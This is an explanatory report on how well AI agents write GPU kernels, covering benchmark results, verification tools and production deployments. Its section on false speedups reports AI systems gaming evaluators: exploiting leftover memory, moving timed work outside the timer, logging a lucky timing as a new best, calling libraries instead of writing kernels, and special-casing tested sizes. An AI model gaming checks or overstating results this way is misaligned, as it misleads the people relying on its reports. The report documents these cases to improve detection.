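The team tested six models on XPU-A, the unnamed accelerator from its agent study. The models again had to write their kernels in FlyDSL, which the team chose to make them learn an unfamiliar language from reference material. All six could edit, build and test code.

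| Model | Correct shapes | Time spent in FlyDSL code | Weighted fraction of roofline | Speed relative to `torch.compile` | Speed relative to production kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 0.107 | 3.06 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 0.059 | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 0.047 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 0.043 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
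| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 38.6% | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 0.012 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The last two columns give the speed on the median operator, counting only the shapes for which the kernel's output was correct. The third column matters because a model could pass by calling PyTorch or a ready-made vendor kernel instead of writing its own.

GPT-5.5 had the best weighted score, at 10.7% of the roofline. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 5.9%, yet it almost matched the production kernel on the median operator. The two results differ because the median counts every operator equally and most are memory-bound, while the operators that take the most time are compute-bound. Opus had a median score of 0.207 on the 16 memory-bound operators but only 0.009 on the 10 compute-bound ones. GPT-5.5 came out ahead because it reached 0.074 on the compute-bound operators.

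A memory-bound kernel runs fast if it keeps data flowing and doesn't fetch anything twice. A compute-bound kernel also has to use well-chosen tiles and time its loads so that the chip's matrix circuits are never idle. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to manage data movement much better than to choose tiles and time loads.

The six models failed on 683 combinations of operator and shape. In 53% of these cases the code did not compile, and GLM-5.1 accounted for most of these compilation failures. In another 38% the kernel ran and returned an output of the right size but with the wrong numbers. Every model solved the nine easiest operators on all shapes. Kernels for the hardest operator, a mixture-of-experts layer in an 8-bit format, passed 22% of the time.

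The models might have done better in CUDA or Triton, which they knew from training. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

### D2K-Bench: newer models and expert designs

*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tests both of those models on 26 tasks for which experts had found a design that needs less arithmetic or moves less data than the obvious program. The expert kernels come from projects such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention.

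One task comes from Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, and updates a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers in five steps. Each step multiplies the matrix by a flipped copy of itself to get a smaller square matrix, then uses that to update the large one. A direct program therefore needs ten multiplications involving the large matrix. The expert design combines the updates from several steps into one square matrix and applies it to the large matrix only after the second and fifth steps. This takes four large multiplications, plus some extra ones between the smaller matrices.

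Each model wrote Triton kernels for NVIDIA's B200 and had up to 350 turns per task. It attempted every task twice, once unaided and once with a written explanation of the expert design, without access to the expert's code in either case. Scores are average speeds relative to the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 produced. A failed task counts as 0.5.

| | Tasks correct, unaided | Score, unaided | Score, with the design explained |
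|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Expert kernels | | 2.33 | |

GPT-6 Astra's kernels were on average 15% faster than the experts' when it worked unaided and 43% faster when the designs were explained to it. Claude Opus 4.8 roughly matched the experts, but only with the explanations. Fable 5's score is 1 by definition and reflects a first working version, not the best kernel it could have written.

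The comparison somewhat favors the models because they could tune their kernels on the same input sizes used for scoring, whereas the expert kernels come from libraries that serve many other uses. Still, the experts' designs were hard to find, and GPT-6 Astra outperformed the expert kernels without those designs.

Li and colleagues also added the explanations one level at a time. Most of GPT-6 Astra's gain came from the general idea behind the algorithm, so even the strongest model sometimes missed a better algorithm that it could turn into fast code once someone described it. The two other models gained more from advice on how to use the GPU than on where to store and move data.

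The Muon task also revealed a problem with scoring kernels against the roofline. The roofline is calculated from the amount of work in the PyTorch program, but a better algorithm can do less work. Some Muon kernels therefore ran faster than their supposed limit, without any error in the code or the timing. The score from NVIDIA's formula isn't meaningful in such cases. For example, a kernel that takes 30 microseconds scores −1 if the roofline is 50 and the baseline is 60. Li and colleagues left the score out of their results for this reason.

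### Why fast kernels lose their advantage inside a serving engine

A kernel can pass all of these tests and still fail in use, because the tests run it alone. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written kernels inside whole models running real requests. Five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, wrote kernels for 132 operators drawn from 11 models. The baselines were the kernels that production software already uses on the B200.

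Tested alone, the kernels from four of the five agents averaged 1.6 to 6.6 times the baseline's speed, depending on the agent and the size of the operator. The team then installed each agent's winning kernels in the models that use them. Only 22 of the 110 combinations of model and agent ran correctly without changes. After the team removed the kernels that caused failures, whole models ran at an average of 0.96 to 1.25 times their original speed, depending on the agent. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

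Of the removed kernels whose fault the team identified, 86% did not fit the surrounding software. Some called C++ code that `torch.compile` could not process, and others crashed on input sizes that the serving engine produced but the isolated test had not included.

Kernels can also interfere with one another. A kernel for a whole layer relies on smaller kernels, which in the first test were the production versions. When the team replaced these with the agents' own, 26 of the 71 winning layer kernels gave wrong results, and part of an image-recognition model dropped from 30.3 to 7.2 times the baseline's speed. When the agents wrote the layer kernels with their own smaller kernels already in place, they produced 80 correct winners instead of 45.

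As Amdahl's law predicts, the largest whole-model gains came where the new kernels took up most of the running time, such as a 2.2-fold speedup for YOLOv10, which detects objects in images. In a model spread over several GPUs, kernels are scheduled alongside data transfers between the GPUs, and Oliaro and colleagues warn that a kernel 1.5 times as fast on one GPU can make such a model slower.

These failures changed the ranking of the agents. The team multiplies the speedup by a correctness score and by coverage, the share of models that run properly:

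| Agent | Speedup | Correctness | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.09 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| KDA | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds planning and review. Claude Code matched or beat KDA at every level in the isolated tests. But with the extra review, KDA produced kernels that worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in six.

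### Other chips and multiple GPUs

AI agents can be much worse at writing kernels for some chips than for others, even in a language that runs on all of them. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing 110 PyTorch operators in Triton for six platforms: NVIDIA, Moore Threads, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX and two that the team kept anonymous. The AutoKernel agent, running GLM-5.0, got 87% of the operators right on NVIDIA's chip and 25% on Iluvatar's.

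Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 was much more consistent, with 83% to 96% of its kernels correct. On one of the anonymous platforms, however, its kernels ran at only 0.18 times the speed of the existing ones, compared with 0.86 times on NVIDIA, and it used 173 million tokens instead of 84 million. Some of the trouble came from the chips' software, including compilers that crashed or rejected code that other compilers accept.

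The source of the operators mattered as well. On an NVIDIA A100, the same agent produced these results:

| Source of operators | Correct | Speed relative to existing code |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 92% | 0.86 |
| vLLM | 68% | 1.02 |
| cuBLAS | 94% | 0.51 |

The vLLM operators were harder to get right because they have unusual rules for handling data such as the KV cache. The cuBLAS operators perform standard mathematics, but NVIDIA's engineers have tuned them for years. The speed figures include only correct kernels.

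Large models add another difficulty because they run on several GPUs that constantly exchange data, usually through NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) has 87 problems in which a model must write a kernel that moves the data between GPUs itself. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 28 problems with one attempt each and 36 with three. For 27 of those 36 problems, it wrote a solution faster than the NCCL version.

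The stronger models mostly wrote code that compiled but gave wrong answers or left the GPUs waiting for one another forever. Each GPU has to send the right part of the data at the right moment, and the models often got the order or the division of the data wrong. Together AI then let Gemini 3 Pro test and revise its code, which raised its number of correct solutions from 24 to 35. Progress stopped after about 20 rounds. The model used the feedback to fix syntax errors and mismatched sizes, but it seldom fixed mistakes in how the GPUs worked together.

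A few kernels were nonetheless new and useful. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a faster version of a step in NeMo-RL, NVIDIA's reinforcement learning library. No optimized public version of that step had existed.

### Why the results differ so much

The choice of comparison can change the result completely, even for the same kernels:

| Kernels | Compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 26 tasks, unaided | Plain PyTorch | About 48 times as fast | Li and colleagues |
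| | Expert kernels | 1.15 times as fast | |
| GPT-5.5, median production operator | `torch.compile` | 3.06 times as fast | Yang and colleagues |
| | Production kernels | 0.85 times as fast | |
| One AI-written multi-GPU kernel (87.9 microseconds) | PyTorch with NCCL (320.6 microseconds) | 3.6 times as fast | Together AI |
| | Roofline (4.99 microseconds) | 0.06 of the roofline | |

For a company that already runs tuned kernels, the useful comparison is with production or expert code. A small research group with plain PyTorch code could gain much more, as METR's break-even estimate suggests. The roofline shows how much faster a kernel could theoretically run, but a kernel that reaches only a low fraction of it isn't necessarily slower than human-written ones, since hand-tuned production kernels can also fall well short of it.

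Time and feedback matter almost as much. In the test by Zang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% of 210 operators right with a single reply, and 87% as an agent that could run its code and fix it. The agent had at most 30 minutes per operator, whereas three of the agents in the FastKernels study typically spent 6 to 12 hours on each. The extra time may be one reason their kernels were mostly faster than existing code, while those in the test by Zang and colleagues were mostly slower.

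Some of the remaining differences in results are due to the models' age. On the D2K-Bench tasks, GPT-6 Astra's unaided kernels were twice as fast as those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which is older still, has the best scores on Atrex-Bench and ParallelKernelBench, so those results probably understate what current models can do with production and multi-GPU kernels.

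## False speedups and how they are caught

Some speedups turn out to be false when someone reads the code, times it again or runs it on a new input size. A search keeps whichever program scores best, so any gap in the evaluator can lead to reward hacking. False gains also come from badly designed tasks, random variation in timings and kernels that are fast only at the input sizes tested.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

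In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which translated PyTorch programs into CUDA and then sped them up by evolutionary search. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported the company's claim that the resulting kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. But Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of only 1.52× on those tasks. Speedups of 50× or more came from a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

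Within days, the Twitter user @main_horse tested the kernels and found that some had avoided the correctness check through a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a common hack of this type, in which the evaluator runs the PyTorch program and leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. If the AI's kernel then gets the same memory for its output and does nothing, the evaluator finds the correct answer there and passes the kernel. Sakana had already caught its system reusing PyTorch's results and thrown out some early tests, Halfacree reports, but it had not fixed every flaw in the evaluator.

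Sakana apologized, tightened the evaluator and said its system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results put the gain closer to 10–100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

That September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out more than 80 flawed tasks. Two of those tasks produced huge speedups:

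- One task multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only rescales each row. The PyTorch program did a full multiplication anyway, zeros included. The AI's kernel rescaled the rows and ran 51 times as fast, but a small change to the PyTorch code would have achieved much of that.
- Another task averaged the results of a convolution down to a single number and then took its softmax. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the final output never depends on the input. The AI's kernel still contained the code for the convolution but wrote out a constant instead, and it ran 124 times as fast.

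Both kernels give the right answers, so a better correctness check would not have rejected them. The diagonal multiplication was also one of the operations behind Sakana's original headline claim.

Other researchers still have to screen out invalid kernels when they use the archive of about 30,000 that Sakana released. For a comparison on 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the code of the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem. If the kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, the team rejected it and tried the next fastest.

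### Work outside the timer

A speed test counts only the work a program does while the timer is running. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an example from a test that asked the model to speed up language model training. The evaluator called one function outside the timed part, and the model moved all the relevant computation into it, so the timed code only had to look up the result. Anthropic excluded the affected runs from the scores, and people checked every run that set a top score.

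Doing work in advance can also be a real improvement. Suppose an operation takes 10 ms, of which 8 ms is preparation. If a program can prepare once and reuse the result for 1,000 calls, the average time drops to about 2 ms per call. If every call needs fresh preparation, each one still takes 10 ms, but timing only the last step would show a fivefold speedup. The evaluator therefore has to time everything the program will repeat in real use.

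### Lucky timings

The same code takes a slightly different time on each run, so a search that keeps the best single measurement will appear to make progress even if the code never changes.

Anthropic gives another example, in which a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to optimize some code. At the end of the job, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST". That run was 1.4% faster than the median, or about two standard deviations below it. If timing errors are normally distributed, about 2% of runs would be that fast by chance.

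The model's notes described the method as "same code, lucky measurement". The gain is tiny compared with Sakana's, but many real improvements to well-tuned code are also only a percent or two, so a search needs a way to distinguish them from measurement noise. Timing both versions repeatedly and comparing their medians would have shown no gain here.

### Passing without writing the kernel

A program can be fast and correct without containing the kernel that the test asked for. In Atrex-Bench, Qwen3.7-Max's programs were correct on 84.8% of the input shapes but spent only 43.8% of their time on the chip running code written in FlyDSL, the required language. Yang and colleagues found three common substitutes: PyTorch's ready-made operations, precompiled kernels from the chip's vendor, and kernels written in Triton.

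The team also counted the operators that each model got right on every shape, and those for which FlyDSL code took up more than half the running time:

| Model | Fully correct operators | Operators mostly in FlyDSL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 23 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 | 6 |

Opus wrote real FlyDSL kernels even for some operators that it did not get fully right. The other three did about as well or worse on correctness and wrote far fewer kernels of their own. A call to a good library doesn't show that a model can write kernels, and it gives no reason to expect the model to handle an operation that no library covers. It may still satisfy a company that only wants fast code.

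### Fitting the tested sizes

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often speedups disappear outside the test. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 optimized 22 scientific and cryptographic kernels for an Apple chip. Each search ran for 10 to 15 rounds and kept the fastest correct kernel. The model received detailed timings for a few configurations, such as input sizes, and Gallego held back one more configuration until the end. No one asked the models to cheat, and the instructions required code that worked for any configuration.

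In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the tested configurations. For 16 of those 53 (30%), the kernel was wrong on the held-out configuration or less than 5% faster. The table gives some examples, with speeds relative to the starting kernel:

| Kernel | Tested configurations | Held-out configuration | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck (cryptography), Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | It had fast code only for polynomials of degree 2 |
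| 3D Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | It switched to a much slower method at untested sizes |
| Binary-field multiplication, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | It ran out of registers in a more demanding mode |
| Lookup proof (cryptography), Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output | A branch that the tests never ran contained a faulty constant |
| Sorting numbers into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | It relied on evenly spread data |
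| Number-theoretic transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 | Memory bandwidth left no room for improvement |

Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to "fingerprinting", in which a kernel is tuned only for the tested configurations. Most of these kernels check the configuration explicitly and branch to special code. In two more failures, the kernel gave wrong outputs on the held-out configuration, and three came from a strategy that suited the test data. The last two were harmless, since the held-out configuration was already close to the hardware limit. The 30% therefore includes some failures that involve no gaming.

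It also leaves out some gaming. The descriptions of three tasks accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four kernels that counted as successes had special code for it. When Gallego removed the information and ran the searches again, the models stopped writing such code. On one of these tasks, GPT-5.5's kernel ran the held-out configuration at 2.31 times the starting speed before the change and 0.68 times after it.

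All the searches ran on a single M1 Pro chip, with one search per task and model, so the exact rate is uncertain. Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches. The sumcheck kernel again became slower on the held-out configuration, this time because of a different shortcut, and the gain in binary-field multiplication did not recur.

Kernel engineers also commonly write special code for particular input sizes. A specialized kernel is a problem only if its reported speed is presented as applying to cases that it handles badly.

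### Why correctness needs a tolerance

A computer stores most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. BF16, the two-byte format from the earlier examples, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. A result exactly halfway between two representable numbers rounds to the one whose last binary digit is zero, which here is 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 in two different orders gives:

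- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Kernels usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces rounding errors but does not remove them. In the common 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves the total unchanged. Fast kernels divide long sums among many threads, so they rarely add numbers in the same order as the reference program, and rounding can make their totals slightly different. A test that required identical outputs would therefore reject most good kernels.

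Evaluators instead accept an output if

|output − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|

Yang and colleagues use an absolute tolerance of 0.01 and a relative tolerance of 0.05, and the kernel has to pass with five sets of random inputs. If the reference is 258, the test accepts any output within about 12.9 of it. A kernel that left one of the 1s out of the sum would pass easily.

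A kernel that writes only zeros can also pass when the correct outputs are small, because zero is within the tolerance if the correct output is, say, 0.005. Lange, Sun and colleagues therefore removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The cryptographic kernels in Gallego's study use whole numbers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order of addition, so his tests could require exact matches.

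### Roofline checks and isolated timing

Comparing a kernel's running time with the roofline minimum exposes a kernel that does nothing. Such a kernel would finish the example multiplication in a few microseconds, far below the 0.138 ms minimum.

The check misses any false gain that stays within the limit, such as a false improvement from 0.9 ms to 0.3 ms or a lucky timing. The check can also wrongly flag a real gain when a better algorithm needs less work than the reference program, as with the Muon kernels in D2K-Bench.

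Careful timing removes several other errors, but each kernel needs a GPU to itself. Measuring 12,388 AI-written kernels for *GPU Forecasters* (2026) took 618 GPU-hours, or about three minutes each. Atrex-Bench adds three precautions:

- It checks that the chip's clock speed is locked, because a chip can speed up or slow down with temperature and load.
- It clears the cache before each run, so that a kernel cannot benefit from data left there by the last one.
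- It tests each input shape in a separate process, which prevents one test from affecting the next.

The evaluator also has to keep the timer running until all the work finishes. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, some kernels have appeared fast because they ran in one GPU work queue while the evaluator timed another. Claude Mythos Preview picked the luckiest of many runs, which even perfect isolation would not have prevented. To correct for this, the evaluator has to time the winning kernel again and ignore the measurement that made it win.

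### Hidden and random inputs

Random inputs catch kernels that return memorized answers. The Stanford lab's tool can draw these inputs from several distributions, including some with occasional very large values and some with only positive values, because a kernel may handle typical values correctly and fail on others. Random inputs do not help when the task's output does not depend on its input, as in the softmax task.

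Hidden sizes and settings are a better test for fingerprinting, but they have to be hard to guess. One model in Gallego's study wrote special code for a standard hash size that nobody had mentioned. Models also wrote kernels that relied on sizes being powers of two, and Gallego caught two of these by testing grids with sides of 192 and 1,536. The evaluator also has to measure speed on the hidden cases, because eight of the nine fingerprinting kernels gave correct outputs there but ran slower than the starting kernel.

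A hidden test loses its value if a search keeps receiving its results. Gallego gives a formula for how far a score can be trusted after repeated use:

r = B × √(((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

Here *N* is the number of randomly chosen test configurations, *k* is the number of bits of feedback the search has received, and *B* is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. With probability 1 − *β*, the kernel's true average score is no more than *r* below its measured score.

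If a ten-round search is told only whether each new kernel beat the old one, it receives one bit of feedback per round. With three configurations and *β* = 0.05, *r* is 1.33 × *B*, which exceeds the whole range of scores, so the formula gives no guarantee. The evaluator would need about 530 configurations to bring *r* down to a tenth of the range. The formula covers the worst case, and most of Gallego's kernels generalized even with far more feedback than this. Keeping a few configurations hidden for a single final test takes much less computation than testing hundreds.

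Reading the code can reveal some problems before any test. Gallego found that a text search for branches on configuration values flagged every explicit fingerprint but could not find the register shortage or the faulty constant. Lange, Sun and colleagues used language models as reviewers. The models reached 82% accuracy on compilation errors, 80% on memory errors and 73% on numerical errors, on sets of 30 kernels where guessing would score 50%. Such reviewers can help decide which kernels to test first, but they are not accurate enough to replace the tests.

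### FpSan

FpSan, a mode of the Triton compiler, lets engineers check a kernel without a tolerance. Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)* explains that the mode replaces each floating-point number with a whole number and does whole-number arithmetic. The results mean nothing as ordinary numbers, but they no longer depend on the order of additions, so an engineer can run the new kernel and a trusted one in this mode and check that the outputs match exactly.

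For BF16, the whole numbers run from 0 to 65,535 and wrap around at the end. FpSan always turns 1 into 1. Suppose that it turns 256 into 40,000 (an invented value). Then:

- (40,000 + 1) + 1 = 40,002
- 40,000 + (1 + 1) = 40,002
- 40,000 + 1 = 40,001, if the kernel forgets one of the 1s

The two correct orders now agree, and the forgotten number is obvious, although it would have passed the test with a tolerance.

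In cp4space's *Schanuel's conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, one of FpSan's developers explains what the tool guarantees. If two programs are equivalent in exact arithmetic, FpSan must give them identical results, provided that they use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, exponentials and the constants −1, 0 and 1, and that their sequence of steps does not depend on the input values. Matrix multiplication and most of attention meet these conditions. The proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory that mathematicians generally believe but have not proved. A mismatch therefore means that the kernels differ mathematically, but a match on some inputs does not prove that they are equivalent.

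FpSan ignores rounding, infinities and invalid results, so a kernel that is badly inaccurate on a real chip can pass. Because it does not preserve the usual rules for logarithms and square roots, it can flag a correct kernel that simplifies √x × √x to x. It cannot replace a check for race conditions, errors in which the output depends on which thread finishes first. It checks only code that runs, so it misses a fault in a branch for an untested size.

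OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says the company uses FpSan to help validate kernels written by GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not give the number of errors found. Triton's developers recommend using ordinary numerical tests alongside FpSan.

### Proofs that two kernels are equivalent

A proof that two kernels are equivalent can cover every input, including those that reach branches no test runs. One way to build such a proof is to write each kernel's output as a formula of its inputs, then use algebra to turn one formula into the other. The faulty constant in Gallego's study was off by only 5 in about 8.6 billion (2³³), but a proof attempt that covered every branch would have failed on it.

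Floating-point kernels are harder to verify because someone has to choose which arithmetic the proof will use. In exact arithmetic, (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256 + (1 + 1), so a kernel that adds the numbers in a new order can be proved equivalent to the original, but the proof doesn't show how large the rounding errors could get. In BF16 arithmetic, the two results differ, so the kernels can't be proved equivalent even though both may be good enough. A more useful proof would show that the outputs always stay within a given distance of each other, which requires a limit on the rounding error at every step.

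An equivalence proof also does not measure speed, so the slow but correct branches in Gallego's kernels would pass. The compiler can introduce a fault that a proof about the source code does not cover. The reference program may also be a poor choice. Sakana's softmax kernel is equivalent to the PyTorch program in exact arithmetic, so a proof would not rule out its 124-fold speedup.

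## AI-written kernels in companies' own systems

Google, OpenAI and Meta have put AI-written kernel code into systems that train or serve their models, and smaller companies are building tools to do the same for their customers. All the figures for production gains come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements without the companies' code and live traffic.

### A faster kernel for training Gemini

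In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, had made a matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini 23% faster than the version Google was already using. It found a better way to divide large multiplications into smaller ones. The change cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much of the training time this kernel took. At 1.23 times its old speed, the kernel needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its old time. If it took a share *p* of the total, then:

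p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

This gives a *p* of about 0.053, so the kernel took roughly 5% of Gemini's training time. This share is calculated from two rounded figures; Google did not publish it. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share was between about 3% and 8%.

AlphaEvolve also edited the low-level GPU instructions of a FlashAttention kernel, making it up to 32.5% faster. Engineers rarely edit these instructions because compilers have usually optimized them heavily. Google did not report whether the change shortened the training or serving time of a whole model. Its announcement mentions only future savings from this kind of work, so the kernel may not have been in production at the time.

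### OpenAI's serving system

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten and optimized the company's production kernels. The company had trained the model to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, open-source languages that OpenAI maintains. Sol also looked for parts of the forward pass (the calculation that predicts the next token) that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. Together, the rewritten kernels and Sol's broader kernel improvements cut serving costs by 20%.

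OpenAI did not describe the kernels it started from or say how much of the serving time they took. If cost is proportional to running time, a 20% cut in cost lets the same chips serve 1.25 times as many tokens. Unless the kernels took all of the serving time, they must have sped up by more than that. They became 1.33 times as fast on average if they took 80% of the time, and 1.67 times as fast if they took half.

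Either way, the gain is larger than in the FastKernels test, where replacing language models' kernels with agent-written ones changed the models' speed by at most 6%. This may be because OpenAI checks whether each change improves the whole system, while the agents in that test mostly wrote kernels in isolation.

### Speculative decoding

Sol also improved its own draft model, a small model that helps the main one produce text faster. A language model normally generates one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory, and with few requests in a batch this takes longer than the arithmetic. Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one fetch:

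1. The draft model quickly proposes the next few tokens.
2. The main model checks all of them in a single pass.
3. The serving engine keeps the proposals up to the first one that the main model rejects, and replaces that one with the main model's choice.
4. The draft model continues from there.

Suppose the text so far is "The ship left the harbor" and the draft model proposes "at dawn and sailed", with each word as one token. The main model accepts the first three words but replaces "sailed" with "headed". The engine adds "at dawn and headed", so one pass of the main model yields four tokens. If the main model had accepted all four proposed tokens, the same pass would have produced a fifth.

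If the draft model proposes *k* tokens and the main model accepts each one with probability *a*, the average number of tokens per pass is:

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

When a draft model proposes four tokens at a time and the acceptance rate is 80%, each pass of the main model produces 3.36 tokens on average. An acceptance rate of 88% raises the average to 3.94, a 17% increase. A faster draft model can also help, even if the acceptance rate stays the same.

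To improve its draft model, Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the model's size, structure and features. It then launched and monitored the training, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI reports that the new draft model increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

A draft model is fairly safe for an AI to redesign because the main model still determines what the user sees. If the new draft model is worse, the main model rejects more of its proposals and the service slows down. A faulty kernel inside the main model, however, could change the answers.

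Sol also worked on the serving system around the kernels. It analyzed live traffic, found causes of uneven load that engineers had overlooked, and tested new rules for routing requests. OpenAI says better load balancing "dramatically" reduced its costs but gives no figure.

The model also tuned the serving engine's settings, such as the batch size, the way a model is split across chips and the handling of the KV cache. The best settings depend partly on the length of the prompts and replies. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test. With Sol, they could generate and test configurations for each kind of workload.

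### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta needs kernels for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, ordinary processors and its own MTIA chips (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). Its system for ranking ads often uses more than 1,500 different models. According to *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper by Meta's KernelEvolve Team, an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one type of chip. Meta built the KernelEvolve system to do this in hours.

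A correct kernel for an operation that a chip doesn't yet support can be more useful than a faster version of an existing kernel, even if the new kernel is not especially fast. Ads models use more than 200 kinds of operations to prepare data, such as sorting ages into ranges. If a chip has no kernel for one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers and send it over the network. For one production model on MTIA, 99% of requests finished within 97 ms with separate servers and within 61 ms without them. The network alone added 10 to 20 ms, and the ads system has to respond in under 100 ms.

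KernelEvolve uses tree search, in which each new kernel branches off from an earlier one. It can use outside models (the paper names Claude 4.5 and GPT-5) or Meta's own. The models' training data included plenty of GPU code but almost nothing about MTIA, Meta's proprietary chip. Without help, they write Triton code suited to a GPU, which fails to compile on MTIA or gives wrong results.

Meta solves this by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt. KernelEvolve has a library of at least 100 documents, with 15 to 40 for each type of hardware. They include chip manuals, optimization advice and sample code, along with rules against cheating, such as a ban on calling ready-made libraries. The system chooses what to show the model in four steps:

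1. It runs the latest kernel and records any errors, the running time and a profile.
2. One agent reads these records and works out what is wrong.
3. A second agent consults an index of the library and fetches the documents that deal with that problem. If they refer to code elsewhere in Meta's systems, it fetches that too.
4. The model receives this material together with the current kernel and its history, and writes the next version.

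For example, one version of MTIA has a grid of 64 processing elements, each with two cores. The documents explain how to make one core move data while the other calculates, and how elements can pass data to their neighbors instead of each fetching it from memory. They also cover circuits that look up the values of common functions in a table. If the compiler rejects an MTIA command, the second agent fetches the language reference. If the profile shows that the lookup circuits are underused, it fetches the list of functions that can use them.

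Successful techniques go back into the library for later searches. Meta also trains smaller models on records of past searches, but KernelEvolve can write code for a new chip without retraining. Engineers mainly have to collect the chip's documentation. Alibaba's agent used reference material for FlyDSL in a similar way.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering site, gives two production results. On NVIDIA GPUs, the system raised the serving throughput of an ads model called Andromeda by more than 60% over a version that already used `torch.compile` and the chip vendors' libraries, a much stronger baseline than plain PyTorch. On MTIA, it raised the training throughput of another ads model by more than 25%, but the post does not describe the earlier kernels. The post gives no production gain for AMD chips.

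A 60% gain in throughput lets Meta serve the same traffic with about 37% fewer GPUs. By Amdahl's law, the operations that KernelEvolve sped up must have taken at least 37% of the original running time. Ads models probably allow larger gains of this kind than language models, because they use many custom operations that the vendors' libraries don't cover.

The gains for single kernels vary much more. The paper reports speedups over PyTorch of 1.25 times for a search operation and 17 times for part of a normalization layer on MTIA.

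### Switching kernels in a live system

A company that wants to use a new kernel needs a way to add it to the serving engine and remove it if something goes wrong. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this called `apply()`, which works with FlashInfer, an open-source library of kernels for serving language models. `apply()` can replace the kernels in SGLang or vLLM without changes to the engine's code.

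The tool relies on a database of kernels and their test results on inputs recorded from real models. Before the engine starts, `apply()` prepares an index:

1. It leaves out test results with errors above a set limit.
2. For each set of input sizes in the remaining results, it picks the fastest kernel.
3. It compiles the kernels it has picked most often, so that they are ready to run.

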